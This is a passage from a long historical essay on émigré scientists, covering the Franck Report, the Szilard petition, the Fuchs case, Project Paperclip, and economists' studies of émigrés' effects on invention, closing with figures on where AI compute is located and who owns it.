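On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. James Franck and six colleagues started their own study only after hearing of this, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). They finished on 11 June. Three of the seven were émigrés: Franck, Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist who had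 worked with Franck in Göttingen until 1933, wrote most of the text. Physics Today's *James Franck science and conscience* suggests that Franck's work on Germany's chemical weapons in the First World War may have made him more alert to the moral questions.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) was mostly about what would happen after the war. It argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium would keep the United States ahead for long, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union was bound to have some uranium. Greater industrial strength would give America more and better bombs but would not protect its cities from a surprise attack. Only an international agreement could do that, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning.

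The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved and perhaps after an ultimatum. For readers who thought an agreement on international control was hopeless, it argued that if an arms race was certain, the United States should delay the race as long as possible, and so should not show everyone that the bomb worked.

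Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the American test. The forecast was very good, and much better than the estimate of about ten years that American officials were counting on.

The government asked four scientists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, to advise on the use of the bomb. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and said that scientists had no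 special competence in political or military questions. Fermi was an émigré, so the dispute was not simply between refugees and their hosts.

### The survey and the petition

In July Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels survey the Chicago scientists. Ptak, a dealer in science books, says about 250 were asked. Section chiefs showed them five options, and each person put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

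| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring about a quick Japanese surrender at the least cost in American military lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
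| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* says that somebody manipulated these figures to suggest that 87% of the scientists favoured military use. The figure has a basis, since it adds together the first three options, which all allowed full use eventually. But it obscures the 72% of voters who first wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender.

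The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, since it could mean bombing a naval base, an empty stretch of coast or a city. Some of the 69 people who chose it might have accepted Hiroshima followed by a pause, while others would have been horrified. The survey is good evidence that few of these scientists wanted immediate, unrestricted use, but poor evidence of how many would have opposed the bombings as they were carried out.

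In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. An earlier draft had opposed any use of the bombs.

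Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final version of the petition. Eugene Wigner was among them, but most were American chemists, biologists and junior physicists. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed. The military stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure.

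Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy. The deputy passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Seeing it would probably have made no difference, since his advisers had settled the question weeks earlier.

After the war, Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the secrecy laws, and wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told the British. He found nothing he could use. Officials drew up lists that sorted the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important", with the dates when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the lists were for retaliation. That is plausible, although signers could have lost security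 clearances after 1945 for several reasons.

In 1939 and 1940 Szilard, Frisch and Peierls changed what governments did because they knew something officials did not. By 1945 the US government had the plants, the bombs and plenty of other scientists to consult, so it no longer needed the émigrés' agreement.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The scientists had more success influencing American law. Their lobbying helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a larger role in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories from the Army to a five-member civilian commission.

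Atomic information stayed secret under civilian control. Congress created a category called "restricted data" for information on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power. This information was secret from the start, whoever had discovered it, until the commission released it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) lists reciprocal sharing of information on industrial uses with other countries among its purposes, but allows it only once there are effective safeguards against military use. The Act made no exception for wartime partners, and most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement.

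Britain had given up its own wartime bomb project to help the Americans, but after the war it could not get the results. Lee recounts that in October 1946 the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, after an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart, told colleagues that Britain must have a bomb whatever it cost: "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it."

Several of the émigrés went back to Britain. Rudolf Peierls returned to his chair in Birmingham. Klaus Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the government's new atomic research establishment near Oxford, and Otto Frisch worked there before moving to Cambridge. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut them off from new American results and from the laboratories where they had worked, but they still remembered their wartime work. William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, relied on what he and other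 members of the British mission had learned at Los Alamos.

Britain's inside knowledge of how the weapon worked saved it a good deal of time but, as in 1941, it lacked the means to produce one. The government still had to build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until October 1952, more than seven years after the American test.

The U.S. Congress relaxed the ban slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the commission share certain restricted data with other nations if the president approved and a congressional committee was informed. Weapon design remained off limits. Full cooperation with Britain resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

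### Klaus Fuchs

One émigré, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb on his own initiative. A German communist, he fled to Britain in 1933, took a doctorate in Bristol and worked under Max Born in Edinburgh. The British interned him in 1940. In May 1941 Peierls hired him to work on the bomb in Birmingham and vouched for him, and the authorities cleared him despite MI5's doubts. He soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence. He became a British citizen in 1942, went to the United States with the British mission in 1943, and gave his Soviet contacts a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

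MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets. In 1949 it learned that a member of the British mission had passed them documents in 1944. Fuchs and Peierls were the main suspects. Fuchs confessed early in 1950 and pleaded guilty at a trial that lasted an hour and a half (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *What did you do to them Klaus?*). The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He was released in 1959 and moved to East Germany, where he became deputy director of a nuclear research institute.

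*The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (Girlando, 2026) cites estimates that espionage by scientists on the Manhattan Project shortened the Soviet programme by two years at most, mainly by helping it avoid dead ends. That is a large effect for a few people, but the Soviet Union also had its own first-rate physicists and a government willing to spend whatever was necessary on mines, reactors and plants. The government had ignored the proposal by Fritz Lange and his colleagues in Kharkov in 1940, but by 1945 it was ready to act on what Fuchs sent.

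### Suspicion of foreign-born scientists

Officials had begun to reconsider their trust in foreign scientists before Fuchs was caught. In November 1946 Groves wrote to the new commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared some people for the Manhattan Project despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, generally because their knowledge was vital. Now that the work was done, he saw no reason to keep them. Wellerstein thinks Groves was partly protecting himself in case one of them caused trouble, and probably had Szilard in mind, among others. The same month an MI5 officer wrote that a refugee scientist's possible security risk would be a prime issue, however valuable the work.

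Fuchs's arrest greatly increased this suspicion. On the day the news became public, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists. It was already tapping Peierls's telephone, and heard his wife Genia ask whether he was in the same danger. She wrote to Fuchs in prison that people would now suspect scientists for years, and even their friends would wonder about them.

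In September 1950 Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, went on holiday and did not return. He had worked with Fermi in Rome and on the wartime reactor project in Canada. The Soviet Union revealed in 1955 that he was living there. Neither MI5 nor the FBI found conclusive evidence that he had been a spy. He later said that pressure from the security services had driven him to leave. That explanation was convenient for a defector, but Harwell had been easing him out since the spring because he had communist relatives. If his account is true, vetting meant to keep his expertise from the Soviet Union helped to send him there.

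The British press and some politicians came to distrust foreign-born scientists in general. One peer wanted to dispense with every scientist from a former enemy country. The government introduced "positive vetting", a much more thorough investigation of people in about 1,000 sensitive posts. In 1953 the *Daily Express* reported that Harwell would hire only British-born scientists with British parents. But birthplace was a poor guide to loyalty. Alan Nunn May, the first atomic spy convicted in Britain, was born there, as were Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, the diplomats who fled to Moscow in 1951.

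Boris Davison, a mathematician at Harwell, was a British citizen who had grown up in Russia, where his parents still lived. MI5 worried that the Soviet government might threaten them to make him cooperate. MI5's interrogator believed he was loyal, and in January 1951 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, took personal responsibility for keeping him at Harwell. Churchill's government was less willing to take the risk. Lord Cherwell, who had brought refugee physicists to Oxford in the 1930s, recommended finding Davison an attractive university post, and in 1953 he moved to Birmingham to work with Peierls.

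Peierls, who had helped to start the British project, had a milder version of the same experience. MI5 thought him loyal, but the American government did not trust him and objected to his access, so in 1957 Harwell told him that he could no longer see classified papers "for reasons of administrative convenience". He resigned as a consultant. Harwell asked him back in 1960, and he returned in 1963.

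In 1964 a minister told Parliament that the government had moved twelve people from their posts since the Fuchs case because they were foreign-born or had relatives in the communist bloc. That figure leaves out people whom Harwell never hired and those who did not bother to apply. Kassimeris and Price think it likely that the rules kept other innocent scientists out of the field, though nobody can say how many.

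### Why few émigrés went back to Germany

Only a small minority of émigré academics returned to Germany for good. The exact share depends on whether one counts visiting professors and people who returned to retire. Max Born, for instance, moved back when he retired from Edinburgh in 1953, partly because Germany had restored his pension and his British one was small. Hans Bethe turned down a chair at Munich, where he had been a student. James Franck and Richard Courant stayed in the United States.

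Most émigrés had good reasons not to return. The Nazis had murdered relatives and friends of many of them, and colleagues who had kept quiet or profited from the dismissals were often still in their posts. By 1945 the émigrés had spent up to twelve years abroad, and many had new citizenship, secure jobs and children who had grown up speaking English. German universities could offer only low pay and damaged buildings, and the Allies restricted nuclear research.

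Money could matter even to someone without a permanent position. Bruno Touschek, an Austrian physicist whom the University of Vienna had expelled because his mother was Jewish, survived the war in Germany, and the British brought him to Glasgow in 1947 to help with a particle accelerator. In 1949 a former professor asked whether he would like to return to Göttingen. *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow. The making of a theoretical physicist* (Pancheri and Bonolis, 2020) suggests that he let the chance pass because the pay was poor. He had been thinking about leaving Britain since September 1949, when the devaluation of the pound reduced what the money he sent to his parents was worth. Pancheri and Bonolis think the Fuchs affair may have influenced his decision to leave, though Fuchs was not arrested until months after Touschek began considering it. He moved to Rome at the end of 1952 and later built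 the first machine to collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts.

In 1949 the American government drew up a list of émigré Austrian scientists whose return to Vienna, then surrounded by the Soviet occupation zone, "should be forestalled at all costs". The list included Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and the physicist Wolfgang Pauli (Hagmann 2023, *Physicists as reparations?*). None of the three lived in the United States. Schrödinger returned to Vienna in 1956, the year after the occupation ended.

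### Recruiting Germany's own specialists

The victors also wanted the scientists and engineers who had worked for Hitler. In July 1945 the United States began a secret programme, later called Project Paperclip, to bring them to America. Its first recruits were mainly experts on aircraft and rockets, including Wernher von Braun. Hagmann puts the total at 642 foreign specialists by the end of 1952, not all of them German or Austrian. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that about 900 Germans and Austrians came to the country under this and later programmes.

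Officials had two aims: "exploitation", which meant using the specialists' knowledge where the United States was behind, and "denial", which meant keeping them away from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Denial became the more important aim as relations worsened. The US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, which was to be in the Soviet zone, to Heidenheim in the American zone, but offered only a few of them jobs in America. The Soviet Union deported German specialists to work in its own defence programmes. Britain had first claim on Alexander Smakula, the inventor of anti-reflective lens coatings, but traded him to the United States for another crystal specialist.

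In the 1930s, private committees chose the refugees, universities employed them, and the American government mostly just decided whether they could enter. By contrast, Hans Ziegler, an engineer who had developed fuses for German bombs and shells, came to an army laboratory in New Jersey in 1947 without a valid visa, before a German court had finished examining his Nazi past. Two years later an officer took him across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls so that he could re-enter the United States legally. Membership of the Nazi Party did not disqualify a recruit. In the 1950s American investigators worried more about communism than about Nazi pasts, and from 1955 they gave candidates lie-detector tests.

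The new arrivals could not work on whatever they liked. The Army kept Ziegler in custody at first, checked his letters and filed regular reports on his behaviour. He later became the laboratory's chief scientist, helped put solar cells on American satellites, and travelled to Europe to recruit others. Government laboratories either did not want Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, or expected trouble with her clearance, so she waited more than six months in New York while officials wrote to over 20 companies on her behalf.

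In 1947 the physicist Werner Kliefoth, then mayor of Heidenheim, called the departing physicists a form of reparations and warned that Germany could rebuild dismantled factories but could not replace lost talent. He was partly too pessimistic, since some specialists refused American offers in order to help rebuild German research, and others, such as Georg Joos, a former head of research at the optics firm Zeiss, went home after a few years. They could return to a country that wanted them. Few of the scientists expelled in 1933 had that chance while it still mattered to their careers.

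## What economists have measured since

Economists have since used German universities to test something close to Kliefoth's claim that lost talent is harder to replace than factories. They have also tried to measure what the United States gained from the émigrés. They mostly count scientific papers and patents, which are much easier to measure than contributions to a weapon.

### Why the dismissals are useful to economists

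It is usually hard to tell how much a scientist adds to a university or a country, because good scientists move to places that are already doing well. A city with many immigrant scientists and many inventions might have had the inventions anyway. In research on recent immigration to the United States, for example, comparisons between states suggest that educated immigrants lead natives to patent more, while comparisons between cities find no significant effect.

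The 1933 law removed people for their ancestry or politics, not because their department was declining or their subject had gone out of fashion. Economists call this a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't plan and that changes one factor for some groups but not others. Heidelberg, for example, lost most of its mathematicians and none of its physicists, though no official had set out to cut mathematics there. Researchers can therefore be more confident than usual that the losses caused later differences between such departments.

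The experiment is imperfect because the losses fell most heavily on larger and more innovative institutions, which might have developed differently from the rest anyway. Economists deal with this by following the same departments or fields from before 1933 until long afterwards, and by checking whether their trends already differed before that year.

### Émigré chemists and American patents

In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger asked whether American inventors patented more in the fields where émigré chemists worked. They chose chemistry because firms normally patent chemical inventions, so patents are a fair record of what chemists invent.

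In a draft of their paper, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) listed all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The regime dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. One was Ernst Berl, a professor at Darmstadt who moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh.

The US Patent Office sorts inventions into classes; for example, it put one of Berl's patents under electrolysis. Between 1920 and 1970, the German and Austrian chemists took out American patents in 166 classes. In 60 of these, at least one patent belonged to an émigré to the United States. The other 106 classes, where only the other German chemists had patents, served as the comparison. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés had American patents, so the other 13 did not affect which classes counted as émigré fields.

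The economists then counted patents by American inventors in every class and year, leaving out the émigrés' own.

| American patents per class per year | Before the dismissals | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 comparison classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The annual number of patents rose by about 108 more in the émigré classes than in the others. The gap fell to 75.4 patents, or 31% of the comparison classes' average of 240.9, after the economists adjusted for the age of each class, the amount of foreign patenting in it, and whether competing firms had agreed to pool their patents.

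The increase was also larger in patent classes where the émigrés had more patents. Classes with a single émigré patent gained about 17 extra American patents a year, too few to distinguish from chance, while classes with three or more gained about 130.

### Separating the émigrés' effect from their choice of field

The 31% could be misleading because it depends on patents that émigrés took out as late as 1970. A chemist who arrived in 1935 might have moved into an American industry because it was already booming, and the method would then credit the chemist with the boom. The émigré classes were about four years younger than the others on average, and young fields often grow quickly.

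To get round this, the economists looked at what the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. These chemists had not been planning to emigrate, so they had not geared their work to fields that were booming in America, as the University of Warwick's *Importing innovation* (2013) explains. The economists used the chemists' earlier fields as an instrumental variable, the method that Becker and colleagues applied to the exemptions in the 1933 law.

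The calculation has two steps. Classes in which a dismissed chemist had patented before 1933 later gained 57.8 more American patents a year than the rest. But many of the dismissed chemists went to Britain or elsewhere, so an early patent only raised the chance that a class became an émigré field in the United States by about 34 percentage points. If the whole gain came from that extra third of the classes, the gain in each of them must have been about three times as large:

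57.8 ÷ 0.339 ≈ 170 extra patents per class per year

This estimate is 71% of the comparison average, more than double the simpler estimate. Moser and colleagues think the simpler estimate is too low because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical firm DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists. If émigrés often ended up in fields where American invention was weak, a simple comparison would understate what they added.

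That is plausible, but the 71% also depends on the doubtful assumption that the dismissed chemists' old fields affected American patenting only through the émigré professors. The economists also found 34 younger German chemists, mostly former students and assistants, who moved to the United States and worked in the same fields as the professors. They presumably count as American inventors in the data, since the economists removed only the professors' patents. The 71% is therefore better read as the effect of a wider group of refugees, not just the 26 professors.

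There was no gap in patenting between the two sets of classes in any year before 1933. One opened afterwards and was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, as one would expect if the émigrés caused it. The check that weakened the results most was a stricter test, which gave each class its own trend from the years before 1933 and measured whether patenting later rose above it. The yearly estimates for the émigré classes stayed about the same size but became much less precise. Many no longer differed reliably from zero individually, although together they still did. The estimates based on the dismissed chemists' old fields also fell, and the economists accept that their main figures may be too high.

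It seems fairly safe to conclude that the émigrés increased American invention in their fields, but the size of the increase is much less certain. One reason is that a trend from the 1920s is a poor guide to 1960, because a small error in the slope becomes a large one after thirty years.

### New inventors

The increase came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields, not from established American inventors. About 58 more newcomers a year entered each émigré class, which is 35% of the average for the comparison classes. Three-quarters of these extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The economists also followed 210,410 people who had patented in these classes before 1933, and those who worked mainly in émigré fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent afterwards.

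Forty-seven people shared at least one patent with one of the émigré professors. Together they had eight patents in the 166 classes before 1933 and 568 afterwards. More than four-fifths of the later patents were purely in émigré classes. Joint patents with the émigrés fall in those classes by definition, but there were only 134 of them. The co-inventors' patenting in émigré fields grew most after 1940, and they still produced 18 such patents in 1967.

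Moser and colleagues conclude that the émigrés increased American invention overall rather than merely shifting it between fields. In their own data, however, the number of people entering the average comparison class fell from 175 a year to 163, possibly because some chose the émigrés' fields instead. Newcomers with no chemical patents may also have given up other useful careers.

### Why this does not measure wartime physics

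The paper begins by describing Szilard, Wigner, Teller, von Neumann and Bethe as the core of the Manhattan Project, but its figures don't test that claim. The economists say that émigré physicists' work is hard to measure because it was often classified and rarely patented.

The chemists' influence also grew much more slowly than the wartime physicists'. It spread through students and collaborators and was greatest about twenty years after they arrived. Projects that had to finish before the war ended could not wait for new people to enter the field. Frisch and Peierls changed British policy within weeks, and Wigner's group had only a year or two to design the Hanford reactors.

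Patents are also a poor measure of capability, because a patent shows that somebody has invented a process, not that anyone can run it in a factory. The study provides no evidence that émigrés made American radar or the atomic bomb 31% better, or sped up their development by any particular amount.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

Economists call people and their skills human capital, and buildings and equipment physical capital. The two are hard to separate because good scientists attract money for laboratories, and good laboratories attract scientists. German universities lost some of each, at different times and in different places. The regime dismissed scientists between 1933 and 1940, and Allied bombers hit university buildings between 1942 and 1945. The bombing destroyed some departments and left others untouched. Which departments were hit depended largely on luck, since British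 crews flew mostly at night and had great difficulty hitting a chosen target.

Waldinger used both events to compare the value of people and buildings. He measured the output of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, by counting papers in leading journals and citations to them.

In the version published in 2016, Waldinger estimates that losing 10% of scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of facilities lowered it by 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how widely departments typically differ from the average.) The 2012 draft had 0.21 and 0.05, so the ratio of about four to one hardly changed. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961 and were slightly ahead of the others by 1970,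 perhaps because they had newer equipment, although that lead appears in only some of the calculations.

The draft also estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by about 9,600 papers, or a third, between 1933 and 1980. It puts the loss from bombing at about 1,000 papers, or 6%. The dismissed scientists themselves accounted for fewer than 1,200 papers, so most of the loss from the dismissals must have come about in some other way.

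Waldinger traces much of the long-run decline in departments' output to hiring. Departments that had lost eminent scientists hired weaker ones for decades. Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist. Eminent scientists attract other good ones, so departments that lost them struggled to rebuild.

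*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) followed scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that those who stayed became less productive when colleagues in their department were dismissed, even very good ones. This is consistent with a loss lasting almost fifty years if the scientists who stayed worked much as before but their successors were worse.

They also bear on Ash's view that scientists learn many skills by working side by side. Doctoral students did suffer when their eminent teachers left, according to an earlier study by Waldinger. Economists who studied American scientists after the death of a star researcher found that the star's co-authors became much less productive. So skills do seem to pass to students and close collaborators, but having a brilliant colleague down the corridor apparently makes little difference. (Some of those who stayed in Germany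 may also have taken over a dismissed colleague's equipment or post, which would hide part of the harm.)

### Did resources matter less than people?

Britain had Frisch, Peierls and Simon but could not build an atomic bomb during the war, which looks puzzling if people are worth four times as much as buildings.

The two can be reconciled because the bombed departments recovered when somebody paid to rebuild them. West Germany grew rich in the 1950s and could afford new laboratories, but a poorer state might have left its chemists in damaged ones for a generation. The results hold when Waldinger leaves out the East German and Austrian universities, where rebuilding may have been slower. They therefore don't depend on those universities, but for the same reason they don't show what happens when a state cannot pay. The first post-war date in the data also seems to be 1950, by which time some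 repairs must already have been complete. If so, even the short-run figure of 0.05 understates the effect of working in a bombed building.

University buildings are also a very small part of what a host power supplies. A mathematician can write papers in a borrowed office, but producing kilograms of uranium-235 required plants like those at Oak Ridge. And the effect of losing a tenth of a department's rooms is a poor guide to the effect of having almost nothing to work with.

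The study does support Kliefoth on universities, since money replaced buildings much faster than it replaced scientists. A rich country that takes in eminent refugees therefore gains expertise it could not quickly buy, which describes the United States in the 1930s rather well. A country without money or industry may be able to do little with the same people. Germany's loss did not automatically benefit another country, as James Franck's work on photosynthesis showed.

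### Soviet mathematicians in America

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, economists could study another sudden movement of scientists, this time into a profession with few spare jobs. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

Between 1992 and 2008 the average Soviet émigré mathematician in America published 27 papers, against about 7 for the average American mathematician who had been active before the Soviet collapse. Soviet censors had opened letters to and from abroad, and mathematics in the two countries had developed separately for decades, so the émigrés also knew things that Americans did not. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.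 The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, before he met a Soviet visitor who could help.

Because the pattern was uneven, Borjas and Doran could compare American mathematicians by how closely their earlier publications matched the Soviet mix of fields, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). After 1992, a mathematician at 1 published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one at 0. Over 17 years this adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American published in that time. Borjas and Doran describe this as the loss to the average American, which is an overstatement because hardly anyone was at 1. Among the ten Americans who had published most, scores ranged from about 0 to 0.6.

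The Americans most exposed to Soviet competition also wrote roughly a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 10%. Those who coauthored papers with an émigré avoided this decline but did no better than before. Early-career mathematicians suffered most. Those with less than ten years' experience whose fields overlapped with the Soviets' became much more likely to stop publishing.

American mathematics had too few jobs and too little funding for everyone. In the academic year 1991–92, people from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics staff, and 12% of new American PhDs in the subject were unemployed. Arthur Jaffe, the chairman of Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle, and all 54 refused. Federal spending on university mathematics fell slightly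 during the 1990s. Journal space and readers' attention were also limited. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those the Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much.

In the 1930s, by contrast, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Emergency Committee paid part of many refugees' salaries, so a university could often hire one without giving up another post. That probably helps explain why physicists met so little organised opposition. Chemistry had a further advantage because industry could employ the newcomers who followed the émigrés into their fields. Established researchers did not produce more in either case. The host gained much more when it had room for additional people than when the émigrés had to compete for a fixed number of places.

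Counting papers may make the Soviet case look worse than it was, since the solution to a twenty-year-old problem counts the same as a routine result. There is also good evidence that knowledge spread, as Americans began to cite Soviet mathematics about three times as often, and citations of papers from before 1990 rose to about 40% above their earlier trend. Translations of many Soviet journals had been available for years, but American mathematicians often seem to have needed contact with Soviet mathematicians before they used the papers, which is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

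*Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (2026) examines why Soviet scientists who were capable but not famous did so differently in the United States depending on the year they arrived, even when they were otherwise similar. It attributes the difference to conditions in the host country, including the immigration rules that followed a 1992 law on Soviet scientists and growing competition from Chinese and Indian doctoral students. Even in good years, some émigrés ended up in laboratories run by more successful compatriots, where they had little contact with other American scientists and few chances to become independent. Studies of prize-winners would miss these people, although most émigré scientists in any period are probably more like them than like Fermi.

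Immigration limits can also deter scientists who are exempt from them. In the 1920s the United States limited immigration from eastern and southern Europe but made exceptions for scientists and students. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San 2025) uses biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists to show that people born in those regions still became less likely to study and work in the United States. The country was therefore already deterring some of the region's scientists when the refugees of 1933 began looking for somewhere to go.

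### The lasting effect of wartime research money

Wartime research funding was another new influence on American science after 1933, alongside the émigrés. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under Vannevar Bush, paid universities and firms to work on military technology and medicine. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, call this one of the largest public investments in applied research in American history. They traced every invention it funded and found that places with a lot of this work became centres of high technology, with more new firms and more jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The spending also permanently steered American invention towards the technologies the OSRD had funded.

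Gross and Sampat think the centres kept growing because firms and skilled people prefer to be near others in the same line of work. Eminent scientists similarly attracted other good scientists to German departments, and losing them made recruitment harder. The loss of buildings to bombing had no such lasting effect. Research contracts pay for salaries, teams and links with manufacturers as well as rooms, so a state that funds research on this scale also builds human capital. The contrast between people and resources is therefore less sharp than Waldinger's four-to-one ratio suggests.

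Wartime funding could also have affected the results for chemistry. The gap between émigré fields and other fields was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the OSRD's influence was still strong. If the OSRD happened to favour the émigrés' fields, some of the 31% increase was due to American government funding. This is plausible because most of the gap's growth came after the war began. The two explanations could both be true, since émigrés may have made a field worth funding, and funding may have given their students jobs.

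These findings concern the OSRD, not the atomic bomb project, which the Army took over in 1942. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat observe that people who want to repeat the wartime success often cite the Manhattan Project, though the OSRD's broader programme would be a better example. The bomb project had one customer and one product, while the OSRD supported many projects that later had civilian uses.

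Industry also matters when scientists leave a rich country. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) examines which countries' firms and institutions cite American-trained scientists' research in their patents. When these scientists emigrate, the new country's share of the citations to their work rises from about 2% to 10%. The American share falls considerably, but the United States still accounts for about half of the world's patent citations to research by its graduates, because its firms are better placed to turn published science into products.

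That is some comfort to a country that loses scientists but has strong industry, and a warning to one with weak industry that hopes to gain from them. But these scientists mostly moved by choice and published their work openly. A government that drives scientists out loses access to any work they stop publishing, and the émigrés working on uranium published almost nothing after 1940.

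## Where AI researchers can work and what they need, 2022 to 2026

The refugee physicists of 1939 could begin work with a desk and a library, but an exiled AI researcher who wanted to build a leading model today would need a host with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, or the money to rent them. Most of those chips are in the United States and belong to a handful of American companies.

### Who has the chips

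*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the best recent estimate of where AI chips are, based on customs records. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reached similar figures by another method, adding up the performance of the large AI machines in its dataset. It found about 75% of that performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI notes that Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares by May 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses Epoch's data, puts the whole European Union below 5%.

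The Chinese share is the hardest to estimate because of smuggling. Researchers measure compute in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's own industry produces far too little to fill the gap. Huawei, its best-known chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

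Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that develop the leading models often rent the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest developers were using in December 2025 and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of theirs.

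| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the five developers were using about 40% of it. The rest was doing other work, which a determined government could in principle buy out or interrupt.

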